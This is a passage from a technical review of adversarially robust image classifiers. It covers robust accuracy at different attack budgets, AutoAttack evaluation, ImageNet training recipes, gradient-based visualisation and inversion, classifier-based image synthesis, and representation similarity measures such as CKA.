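Networks keep some robustness beyond their training budget, but it falls quickly as the test budget grows. At twice the training budget, the network trained at 0.25 keeps about three-quarters of the robust accuracy it had at its own budget, and the network trained at 1 keeps about a third. At four times the training budget, robust accuracy is 20.66% for the network trained at 0.25 and 4.97% for the one trained at 0.5. ImageNet networks trained with L∞ budgets behave similarly. A ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 scores 33.38% at that budget, 12.73% at 8/255 and 1.37% at 16/255.

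Robust accuracy depends on clean accuracy, which is the share of images a network classifies correctly without an attack, and on the survival rate, which is the share of those answers that remain correct under attack. As the training budget grows, clean accuracy falls and the survival rate rises. On CIFAR-10 at a test budget of 0.5, the survival rate is 67%, 77% and 84% for networks trained at budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but because clean accuracy falls, the network trained at 0.5 has the highest robust accuracy. On ImageNet, networks trained at L∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 have similar robust accuracies when tested at 4/255 (33.38% and 33.03%), although their clean accuracies are 62.42% and 47.91%. Networks with equal robust accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how strongly a perturbation affects them.

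### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed on more images. Running the same attack for longer is a poor check, because it can keep failing for the same reason. The library's ResNet-50 scores 35.16% after 20 steps and 35.09% after 100, which shows only that extra steps of this attack make little difference.

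An attack that follows the gradient can fail because its step size is unsuitable, because the usual loss is nearly flat and gives little direction when the network is very confident, or because it pushes towards one wrong class when another is closer. AutoAttack, now the usual test, combines four methods to cover such cases. The first adjusts its own step size. The second does the same, but uses a loss that does not flatten when the network is confident and targets particular wrong classes. The third searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth uses no gradients, and instead changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

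*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a network tested at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The network classified 46 of the clean images correctly. That number fell to 29 under ordinary projected gradient descent, 27 under AutoAttack's first method, and 26 when a version of AutoAttack's second method was added.

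On ImageNet, robust accuracy can be several points lower under AutoAttack than under projected gradient descent. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports both results for four L∞-trained networks on the same 1,000 images. At 4/255, ResNet-101 scored 46.5% after 100 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.2% under AutoAttack. Swin-L, a large transformer, scored 63.9% and 62.3%. The gap may be smaller for L2 attacks. The library's CIFAR-10 network trained at ε = 0.5 scores 70.11% in MadryLab's test and 69.24% in the AutoAttack test of Croce and colleagues, while its L∞ counterpart falls from 53.29% to 49.25%. The 35.09% for ImageNet at ε = 3 is therefore probably too high, but perhaps not by much.

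### The training attack and the number of runs

A weak attack during training changes the network itself. If the Salman attack starts from the original image, it reaches the edge of the ball on the second of its three steps, which leaves little more than one step for improving the perturbation's position along the edge. Some training images therefore get a milder perturbation than the budget allows.

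*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) compared networks trained on Restricted ImageNet with one-step and seven-step attacks at ε = 3. The one-step network was more accurate at small test budgets and the seven-step network at large ones, so training with the weaker attack was somewhat like training with a smaller budget. On two GPUs, training took 17.7 hours without attacks, 39.8 hours with one-step attacks and 127.5 hours with seven-step attacks.

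Three attack steps may be enough to avoid most of this effect. Wang and colleagues varied the number of attack steps in the final stage of training a transformer on full ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Going from one step to two lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.2% and raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.3%. A third step changed each figure by only 0.2 points. An L2 budget as large as 3 or 5 may need more steps, since the loss can curve more within a larger ball.

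The library's network and the Salman ResNet-50 have the same architecture and the same budget, ε = 3, but their clean accuracies are 57.90% and 62.83%. This 4.9-point gap is almost three-quarters of the clean accuracy lost between ε = 3 and ε = 5 in the Salman family. The library's network was trained on seven-step attacks, which may explain part of the gap. A milder training attack cannot fully explain such differences, however, because among ResNet-50s trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255, the Salman network is more accurate than the library's both on clean images (64.02% to 62.56%) and under AutoAttack (34.96% to 29.22%). MadryLab used standard training settings without tuning them and expected tuning to add a few points of robust accuracy. ε alone therefore does not determine what a network has learned, and results from different training recipes should not be combined into one series.

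Random variation between training runs is harder to judge, because each setting in the Salman family seems to have only one trained network. File names in the public release, Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), give the architecture and the type and size of the budget, but no run number (for example, "wide_resnet50_4_l2_eps0.01"). Salman and colleagues report averages over ten random trials, but in those trials they repeated only the transfer of the networks to other datasets, not the training on ImageNet.

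An independent run gave similar results for one L∞ setting. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained their own ResNet-50 with a similar 90-epoch schedule in *EasyRobust*, a toolkit for training and testing robust models. It scored 65.1% on clean images and 34.9% under AutoAttack at 4/255, within about a point of the Salman network on both. No such check is available for the L2 networks, so a difference between two neighbouring budgets in a single architecture could be an accident of one run, though a trend across several budgets and all four architectures is unlikely to be.

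A drawback of the shared recipe is that its schedule may suit ε = 5 less well than standard training, so the networks with the largest budgets may be further from their best possible results. Any change in their representations could then come partly from incomplete training, or simply from making more mistakes. Comparing the widest network at ε = 3 with the standard ResNet-18 would keep clean accuracy almost constant, but the architecture would change along with the budget.

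### ImageNet robustness in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all recent work on robust ImageNet models uses an L∞ budget of 4/255. A Salman ResNet-50 trained with this budget has 63.86% clean accuracy, close to the 62.83% of one trained with an L2 budget of ε = 3. In the ImageNet ranking that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software, the top model is a Swin-L with 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% under AutoAttack. Every ranked model comes from a paper published in 2024 or earlier. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues still chose a Swin-L and a ConvNeXt-L from a 2023 paper to represent the state of the art. ConvNeXt is a convolutional design that borrows features from transformers.

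The best result, higher than any in that ranking, comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a transformer with about a billion weights on ImageNet and 1.3 billion captioned web images. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on small images with one- or two-step attacks, then finished on larger images with three-step attacks. The model reached 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the second figure is higher than a standard ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images.

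Size explains only part of the progress since the Salman models. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained a ConvNeXt-T with 28.6 million weights, slightly more than ResNet-50 has, and added a convolutional stem, a pair of small convolutional layers at the input. Trained from random weights for 50 epochs, the network scored 37.6% at 4/255, not far above the Salman ResNet-50's 34.96%. Starting from a fully trained standard network raised this to 42.2%, heavier random alterations of the training images to 47.5%, and 300 epochs of training to 49.5%. The Salman recipe has none of these improvements, so its networks probably lose more accuracy at each budget than they would with current methods.

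L∞ training also gives some protection against L2 attacks, but the amount varies widely. Singh and colleagues tested their networks at an L2 budget of 2. A perturbation of that size would stay well within the L∞ limit if spread evenly, but an attack can concentrate it on a few pixels. The ConvNeXt-T trained from random weights scored 37.1% under the L∞ attack and 28.9% under the L2 attack without the convolutional stem, and 37.6% and 40.2% with it. The two kinds of robustness can also move in opposite directions. When the version without the stem started from a standard network, altering the training images more heavily raised its L∞ result from 41.6% to 46.5% but lowered its L2 result from 42.4% to 38.1%.

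*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reached a similar conclusion with 32 attacks of five types on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Robustness to one type of attack did not always carry over to another type and sometimes reduced robustness to it, and the results depended on the size of the perturbations tested.

Wang and colleagues' largest model scored 70.4% at an L2 budget of 2, almost the same as under the L∞ attack. But its training ended on 336 × 336 images. If the test also used that size, the same L2 length was spread over more than twice as many values, so it was comparable to a budget of about 1.3 on a 224 × 224 image. In the same paper's figures for a ConvNeXt-L from Singh and colleagues, increasing the test image size from 224 × 224 to 320 × 320 raised the L2 result from 47.0% to 56.2%, but the L∞ result by only 1.7 points.

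The ranking by Croce and colleagues covers L2 attacks only on CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.5. Its ImageNet lists cover L∞ attacks at 4/255 and corruptions such as blur and noise, so comparing L2-trained and L∞-trained ImageNet networks requires results from separate papers. At a test budget of 2 and an image size of 224 × 224, the library's ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 keeps 74% of its correct answers, and the ConvNeXt-L trained at 4/255 keeps 61%. The ConvNeXt-L still classifies more images correctly under attack, 47.0% against 43.0%, because its clean accuracy is higher, at 77.0%. It was also tested with AutoAttack, a stronger attack, so the gap in the share of correct answers kept may be smaller than these figures suggest.

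## Gradients and reconstructed images: what the features respond to

Accuracy measures how often a network is right, but not which patterns in an image led to its answer. To find those patterns, researchers use the gradient with respect to the pixels, which is also the main tool of adversarial training. They either display the gradient as a picture or change the image along it, far beyond the training budget, and look at the result. The result often looks like an object when the model is robust, whereas standard models usually produce noise or something close to the starting image.

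### Three procedures

The simplest of these pictures is a plot of the loss gradient. Tsipras and colleagues made theirs in three steps:

1. Run an image through the network and compute the loss for its correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Each entry measures how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased.
3. Clip extreme entries to within three standard deviations of the mean, rescale all entries to the range from 0 to 1, and display them as an image.

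The plots looked like noise for a standard network trained on Restricted ImageNet, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for a network trained at ε = 1. Tsipras and colleagues found the same contrast on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but described these experiments as exploratory.

A single gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Feature visualisation follows the gradient for many steps to find an image that strongly activates one unit, meaning one of the 2,048 numbers in the representation:

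1. Start from random noise or an arbitrary photograph.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move the image a fixed distance along that gradient, then return to step 2.

Inversion uses the whole representation. Let f(x) be the representation of a target image x. The aim is to find an image x′ with the same representation:

```
minimise over x′:   ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂
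```

1. Compute f(x) once and keep it fixed.
2. Set x′ to an unrelated photograph or to noise.
3. Compute the distance between f(x′) and f(x), and its gradient with respect to the pixel values of x′.
4. Move x′ a fixed distance in the direction that reduces the distance, then return to step 3.

Engstrom and colleagues used 200 steps of length 1 to maximise a unit's activation and 10,000 to invert a representation. Their limit of 1,000 on the total L2 change had no effect, because two 224 × 224 images with values between 0 and 1 are at most 388 apart. They added no term that rewards smooth or natural-looking images.

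### Inverting standard and robust representations

For a standard ResNet-50, inversion produces pairs of images that look completely different to a person but have nearly the same representation. Inversion starts from one photograph and adjusts it to match the representation of another, and the result still looks much like the first. Since the final classifier takes only the representation as input, it gives both images in the pair almost the same scores.

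With a network trained at ε = 3, the same procedure produced images that showed the same kind of object as the target and had similar visible features, though they did not match it exactly. This held for different starting images. Engstrom and colleagues mainly showed results from Restricted ImageNet and found nearly identical behaviour on full ImageNet.

A recognisable solution exists for the standard network too, because the target image matches the target representation exactly. The search does not reach it because another solution lies much closer to the starting image. Inversion therefore tests whether very different images can share a representation, and how far the search must go to find one, rather than whether the representation contains enough information to identify the object.

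Engstrom and colleagues measured this distance by limiting how far x′ could move from its starting image. The standard network came close to the target representation within a small limit, but the robust network did so only when the limit was much larger than its training budget of 3. Even under tight limits, where the match was poor, some features of the target appeared in the image. Adversarial training affected the network's behaviour well beyond the small perturbations used in training.

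Engstrom and colleagues also reconstructed images from outside the Restricted ImageNet network's training classes. Starting from noise, they used the network's representations to recover recognisable versions of photographs from other ImageNet classes and of structured random patterns. Separating nine broad classes does not directly require encoding such images, so the representation must include general visual properties, though colours, edges and layout may account for much of the resemblance.

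Inversion can also blend two images. Averaging their pixels leaves both objects faintly visible. Engstrom and colleagues instead averaged the two representations and inverted the result. With the robust network, the intermediate images looked plausible and the objects did not appear overlaid, while those from the standard network looked much like the pixel averages. Later experiments have used inverted images to test, for example, whether two networks have similar representations, or whether people recognise images that a network represents in nearly the same way as the original.

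### Visualising single units

Optimising an image to maximise one unit's activation in a standard network often left the image almost unchanged or added patterns that were hard to interpret. In the ε = 3 network, maximising a given unit tended to produce the same recognisable feature from different starting images, including noise. Engstrom and colleagues also found the same features in the test photographs that activated each unit most strongly. These photographs are useful evidence because they do not depend on the optimisation.

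They could also add a feature to an existing photograph by stopping early, as soon as the chosen unit had a larger value than any other unit. One unit added stripes and another added red limbs, while the rest of the photograph stayed recognisable.

Researchers had long produced attractive visualisations of standard networks by adding regularisers, which favour natural-looking images. Common methods randomly shift or rotate the image during the search, smooth the gradients, or restrict the search to images that a separate generator can make. Engstrom and colleagues objected that regularisers make it hard to tell what the network has learned from what the regulariser adds. They also compared the robust network with VGG16, a standard network known for good visualisations. Random shifts and rotations improved VGG16's pictures, but the features in them were still harder to recognise than the robust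 network's.

The attack used in training need not be very strong to produce recognisable features. Goodwin and colleagues found such features on Restricted ImageNet with their one-step training at ε = 3.

### Making images with a classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used a robust ResNet-50 to generate images. They drew each starting image at random from a Gaussian distribution fitted to shrunken photographs of the chosen class, which gave a blurred arrangement of typical colours. They then took 60 gradient steps to lower the loss for that class, letting the image move up to an L2 distance of 40 from its start. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 40 changes each pixel's colour values by about 26 grey levels, compared with about 2 for the network's training budget of 3.

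The images generated on full ImageNet were often recognisable, and Santurkar and colleagues displayed randomly selected samples. They used two automatic measures to compare the images with those of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. The Inception Score is higher when a standard classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover many classes. The robust classifier scored 259.0, BigGAN 233.1 and real training images 331.9. The robust classifier did far worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images and where lower is better. It scored 36.0, against BigGAN's 7.4.

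Santurkar and colleagues gave a plausible reason for the disagreement, which is that their images are essentially very large adversarial examples and can also fool the network that computes the Inception Score. The high score is therefore weak evidence of realism. The second measure fits better with the method, which adds strong class features to a blurred background without ensuring that the whole image is typical of real photographs.

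The same gradient steps could fill in missing patches, turn sketches into pictures and sharpen small images, though the measured benefit was sometimes small. When Restricted ImageNet images were enlarged eightfold, the robust classifier scored 21.53 on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, compared with 21.30 for ordinary interpolation. The classifier's images still looked sharper, especially around the object.

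A classifier also does not need to be especially accurate to generate recognisable images. The ImageNet network used for these images classified only 45% of test images correctly, well below the other two ResNet-50s trained at ε = 3. A network that produces recognisable images of a class has learned some of its features, but may not reliably distinguish it from similar classes.

These methods can also reveal unwanted shortcuts. Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras, then used them to turn images of one animal into images of the other. An L2-trained network changed the stripes, but an L∞-trained one failed, apparently because it had learned to associate horses with blue sky.

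### Recognisable gradients without adversarial training

The experiments so far compare standard networks with adversarially trained ones, so they cannot show whether the attacks during training are essential. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested another way to obtain robustness on full ImageNet. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's outputs:

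```
f_σ(x)  =  average of f(x + noise),   noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value
```

The averaged classifier comes with a guarantee. If p₁ and p₂ are its two highest class scores, expressed as probabilities, no perturbation shorter than

```
(σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]
```

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the guaranteed L2 radius is 0.53. In practice, a computer can only estimate the average from a finite number of noisy copies.

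Kaur and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, with no adversarial examples, and smoothed it with σ = 0.5. They then modified images over 300 steps to raise the score of a target class, keeping each within an L2 distance of 40 from the starting image. The images developed visible features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network, but they often lacked overall coherence. For example, one image of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. A smoothed network that also used adversarial training gave images of about the same quality.

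This is consistent with the earlier finding that training on noise is a poor defence, because randomised smoothing also averages over noise when it classifies an image. A narrow region in which the network predicts a different class therefore has little influence on the result. The smoothed network's gradients are also averages. Kaur and colleagues usually used 20 noisy copies per step. A single copy gave slightly less developed images, but much of the averaging still happens over 300 steps with fresh noise.

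They also varied the noise level σ, which plays a role similar to ε. At σ = 0.25, the procedure tended to scatter features of the target class across the image, while at σ = 1 it tended to draw one coherent object. Larger σ makes the classifier more robust but less accurate, so the clearest objects came from the less accurate classifiers.

### Whether gradients mark the useful pixels

A gradient plot can look like an object without marking the pixels that matter for classification. To test this without relying on appearance, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, used a procedure called DiffROAR:

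1. Train a network and compute the gradient of its predicted class score for every image.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by the size of their gradient.
3. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
4. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

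A positive result means pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class than pixels with small ones. Random rankings give zero on average. The new networks are needed because the original was never trained on images with most of their pixels missing.

Shah and colleagues ran the test on SVHN, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 ImageNet images in ten broad classes. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the result was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. For networks trained with L2 or L∞ budgets, the result was positive, and it grew with the training budget at every k on all four datasets.

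This is some of the most direct evidence that the size of the budget matters, but the test measures whether the selected pixels help a new network, not whether the original network used them. The pattern of deleted pixels may also outline the object, which could let a new network partly recognise the class from the mask.

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern, placed one above the other in random order. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their answers, so both relied on the digit. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of a robust ResNet-18 trained at ε = 2 highlighted only the digit.

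Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. A gradient measures how a network's output would change if a pixel changed. In BlockMNIST, digit strokes in the other half of the image would be evidence for a class, so a standard network can be sensitive to pixels in that half even when it contains nothing useful. When they always put the digit at the top, the gradients of standard networks highlighted only the digit.

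They also proved that leakage can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer when the signal in the training data can appear in any of several positions. For a classifier that separates the classes by the largest possible margin, the gradient can be equally large at all those positions, whichever one holds the signal. In a small simulation with five possible positions, a standard network behaved this way, while a network trained with an L∞ budget of 0.35 responded mainly at the position that held the signal.

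### Off-manifold robustness and too large a budget

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offered an explanation that also predicts what happens when the budget becomes too large. They start from the idea that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. Small movements along this surface turn one plausible image into another, while movements off it add patterns that natural images do not contain.

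At each image, the gradient splits into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. The share that lies off the manifold is

```
‖off-manifold part‖²  /  ‖whole gradient‖²
```

Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small Gaussian noise, this share equals the squared change in output caused by the off-manifold part of the noise, divided by the squared change caused by all of it. Off-manifold noise therefore causes little of the change in output if and only if the network's gradients lie mostly along the manifold.

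A simple case shows why robust training can have this effect. Suppose images have two pixels, the second pixel is always 0.5, and a classifier's score is x₁ + 3x₂. The gradient is (1, 3), so 90% of its squared length lies off the manifold. Because x₂ never varies, the second weight doesn't help distinguish the training images, and a penalty on the gradient can reduce it to zero without reducing accuracy. Reducing the first weight would bring the scores of different images closer together and raise the classification loss. The penalty therefore removes the off-manifold part of the gradient first, and affects the useful part only as the penalty gets stronger.

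Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18s. They used L2 adversarial training, randomised smoothing and a gradient penalty, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. To estimate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and then rebuilds it. This gave 128 directions along the manifold at each image, out of 3,072 in pixel space. A gradient with no preference for these directions would have about 4% of its squared length along them.

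They then compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images. Its output gives an estimate of the direction that makes an image more probable. All three training methods went through the same stages:

| Strength of robust training | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
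| Weak | High | High | High | Noisy |
| Intermediate | Low | Almost unchanged | Still high | Most similar to the diffusion model's |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Less similar again |

They call the intermediate stage Bayes-aligned because an ideal classifier that knew the true probability of every class would also have gradients along the manifold. Its gradients would be even more selective, because anything that does not depend on the class, such as an irrelevant background, cancels out when the classifier compares classes, leaving only the informative parts of the image.

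For full ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues used the Salman ResNet-18s. Similarity to the diffusion model's gradients rose gradually with the training budget, and they reported no decline. When they trained their own networks on 64 × 64 versions of ImageNet and increased the budget further, both similarity and accuracy fell. The budget at which this happened cannot be applied directly to 224 × 224 images because the image sizes differ.

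The ImageNet result does not fit neatly into the three stages, because the Salman ResNet-18s lose accuracy at all but the smallest budgets. Their gradients can therefore become more like natural images even as classification gets worse. This may be because removing fine details helps the gradient resemble a photograph but also makes similar classes harder to separate.

The measurement is also indirect. The similarity score compares activations in AlexNet, and for full ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues shrank the images to 64 × 64 before giving them to the diffusion model. They acknowledged that the diffusion model is only a rough substitute for an ideal classifier, and that they had not rigorously proved that robust training of deep networks produces off-manifold robustness.

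Other comparisons across budgets are less systematic. Santurkar and colleagues found almost the same synthesis results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 as at ε = 0.5. *MAGIC* (2022) used a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a small budget to keep its accuracy high, and reported that gradients gained structure as ε increased. Engstrom and colleagues compared inversions only at ε = 0 and ε = 3, so their results cannot show where between those budgets the images become recognisable.

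### How much a recognisable picture proves

A reconstructed image that looks like a dog may be more persuasive than it should be. The resemblance might result mainly from smoothness, meaning that the network's output changes slowly as the image changes, and people are good at seeing dogs in vague shapes. Neither explanation would reveal much about how the network classifies ordinary photographs.

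Smoothness helps make gradients recognisable, since randomised smoothing and gradient penalties both have this effect. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than the input does. With a suitable training loss, their gradients point towards the nearest real example of another class, and following them can give convincing feature visualisations.

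But smoothness only limits how quickly the output can change and does not determine which change to the image affects it most. A linear classifier with very small weights is extremely smooth, yet its gradient looks like noise if its weights do. A smooth network may force an attacker to make a large change, but if that change looks like a dog, the reason must come from the training data. In Srinivas and colleagues' account, robust training suppresses sensitivity in general, while the classification loss preserves it where it is needed to classify the training images.

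The search method also affects image quality. Using the same network, Kaur and colleagues got better-looking images by raising the target class's raw score than by lowering the usual loss. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) improves the optimisation and obtains high-quality images from discriminative models, which learn only to classify or compare images. It concludes that such models keep much of the information needed for generation. The poor images that plain gradient ascent produces from a standard network are therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the relevant features. They more strongly suggest that the network also responds to many patterns people would not recognise, and that gradient ascent finds these more easily.

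Another weakness of class-score gradients is that they can change arbitrarily without affecting a standard classifier's loss or accuracy. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 proof of this by Srinivas and Fleuret. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes each score's gradient but not the differences between scores, so the predictions stay the same. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because their training attacks depend on the gradients. That argument does not cover this example, since the added function leaves the loss unchanged on attacked images too. The gradient of the loss does not have this problem, and Shah and colleagues got similar results with both kinds of gradient.

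*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) tested whether training a network to have recognisable gradients makes it robust, using an objective that directly rewards such gradients. The resulting networks were significantly more robust on several datasets and architectures, and robustness increased as the gradients became better aligned with human perception. The objective also improved existing forms of adversarial training. These results make it unlikely that recognisable gradients are only a visual side effect, as sceptics have suggested, though they do not show that the network classifies for the same reasons as a person.

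*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines a network's perceptual manifold, roughly the set of all inputs that the network assigns to a class. It compares the manifold's main directions of variation with those of natural images. The overlap was no better than chance for standard models and only slightly better for the most robust ones. So even if following a robust model's gradient from a sensible starting point produces a recognisable dog, most of the other inputs that the model classifies as dogs may still look nothing like one.

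### Robust classifiers in newer image generators

Recent work seldom uses a robust classifier as a generator on its own, and more often uses it to guide a separate generator. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps, and the gradient of a classifier can push each step towards a chosen class. With a standard classifier, the gradient may raise the class score by adding patterns that people can't see. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) therefore trained a robust classifier on partly denoised images, and got better images than with a standard one. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* applies the idea to flow models, a related type of generator, and trains its guiding classifier with projected gradient descent. Guidance avoids the main weakness of Santurkar and colleagues' method, because the generator keeps the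 whole image realistic and the classifier only has to supply the features of the class.

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) instead aims to balance classification, robustness and generation in a single model. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust ImageNet networks to explain classifiers' decisions. Its method searches for a counterfactual, an altered version of an image that would receive a different label, and measures the size of the alteration by how much it changes the robust network's features. This keeps the search from relying on invisible pixel patterns, so the path from one label to the other tends to pass through visible changes.

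The same property can make a network less private. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a classifier tries to reconstruct what its training images looked like, often by searching through the outputs of a generator. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that adversarial robustness predicts how much such attacks can recover. It proposes that because a generator can only produce natural-looking changes, the attack can't use the noisy parts of a standard network's gradient. A robust network's gradient contains more changes that the generator can make, which gives the attacker better directions at every step.

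## Similarity measurements between models and between layers

Inverted images and gradient plots describe one network at a time, so testing whether a larger attack budget leads different networks to the same representation requires a measure of how similar two representations are. Because separately trained networks may store the same features in different units, similarity measures use the same set of images for each network and compare which images lie close together and which lie far apart in its representation.

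### Centred kernel alignment

The most popular measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Run the same images through two networks and write the activations of the chosen layers as two tables, R and R′, with one row per image and one column per unit. Subtract the mean from each column. Then

```
CKA  =  ‖R′ᵀR‖²  /  ( ‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖ )
```

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator is large when units in one network rise and fall together with units in the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Rotating, shifting or rescaling a representation, or reordering its units, leaves the score unchanged.

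A small example uses four photographs: a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. Network A has one unit with activations 1, 1, −1, −1, which separates cats from dogs. Network B has the same unit plus another with activations s, −s, s, −s, which separates indoors from outdoors. R′ᵀR then has the entries 4 and 0, ‖RᵀR‖ is 4, and ‖R′ᵀR′‖ is 4√(1 + s⁴), so CKA = 1/√(1 + s⁴). The last column of the table gives Procrustes similarity, another measure.

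| Strength s of B's extra feature | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

At s = 0.1, network B makes a distinction that A cannot, yet CKA still rounds to 1.00. This is a serious limitation here because several theories predict that adversarial training removes faint features first. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji et al., 2022) cites earlier work showing that CKA can miss the deletion of components that correlate strongly with accuracy.

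Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, therefore used CKA alongside three other measures:

- Procrustes similarity rotates or reflects one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains.
- Nearest-neighbour overlap finds each image's ten nearest neighbours in both representations and divides the number they share by the number of different images in the two lists, so five shared neighbours give 5/15, or 0.33.
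- Representation topology divergence compares features of overall shape, such as clusters and loops, and adds up the differences. It has no fixed scale, so it can only show trends.

A few images can also dominate the CKA score, and in early layers the score may depend more on the choice of images than on the networks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), which compares language models with vision models, warns that a network's depth and width can also distort similarity scores. Comparing the same architectures at several budgets keeps depth and width fixed, so a trend across budgets is more reliable than any single score.

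### Features that occur together

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, identified a problem with CKA that comes from the images rather than the formula. Suppose one network recognises cats only by their ears and another only by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the ear unit and the tail unit are active on the same images, and CKA is close to 1 even though the networks have no feature in common.

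The remedy was to compare networks on inverted images. For example, a photograph of a teapot is adjusted until the ear network represents it like a particular cat. The search adds ears but not a tail, because only ears bring the representation closer to the target. Across many such images, the ear unit still varies with the target's class but the tail unit does not, so CKA falls. The starting photograph must come from a different class, since another cat might already have a tail.

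On ordinary ImageNet validation images, the average CKA between nine standard architectures was 0.67. On inverted images it was much lower, which suggests that these architectures rely on rather different features. This is compatible with the finding that an attack on one network often fools others, because an attack succeeds if the other network puts the image in any wrong class, while CKA is high only if both networks arrange the whole set of inverted images in the same way.

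As robustness increased, networks with different architectures became more alike on inverted images. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, whatever their architecture, because robust training strongly limits the functions that a network can learn. Their conclusion modifies an older universality hypothesis, which holds that all networks trained for the same task are highly similar. If the modified version is right, researchers could study one robust network in detail and apply much of what they learn to other robust networks.

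### Shared invariances and the overlap with standard networks

Jones and colleagues also found an asymmetric overlap between robust and standard networks, which means that the similarity depends on which network produced the inverted images. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, measured both directions with a closely related method. They call one network the reference, f, and the other the target, g:

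1. Take a set of ordinary images X.
2. Starting from random noise, invert f's representation of each image to get a second set, X′. The reference network is then almost invariant to the change from X to X′.
3. Run both sets through g and compute the CKA between g's two sets of representations.

```
shared invariance of g with f  =  CKA( g(X), g(X′) ),   where f(X′) ≈ f(X)
```

A high score means that g's representations of the inverted images are also similar to its representations of the originals. The experiments used ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with L2 adversarial training for the robust networks. The table uses representations from the last layer before the classifier. Rows with two figures give the scores in both directions for a pair of networks of the same type.

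| Reference network | Target network | CKA on ordinary images | Shared invariance | Same prediction on inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 52% and 35% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 89% and 90% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.536 | 0.509 | 56% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14% |

Two standard networks that differ only in their random starting weights look almost identical on ordinary images, but share far fewer invariances than two robust ones. In the last two rows, a standard network gives the same label as the robust network to more than half of the robust network's inverted images. The robust network matches the standard network's label on only 14% of the standard network's inverted images, little better than guessing among ten classes.

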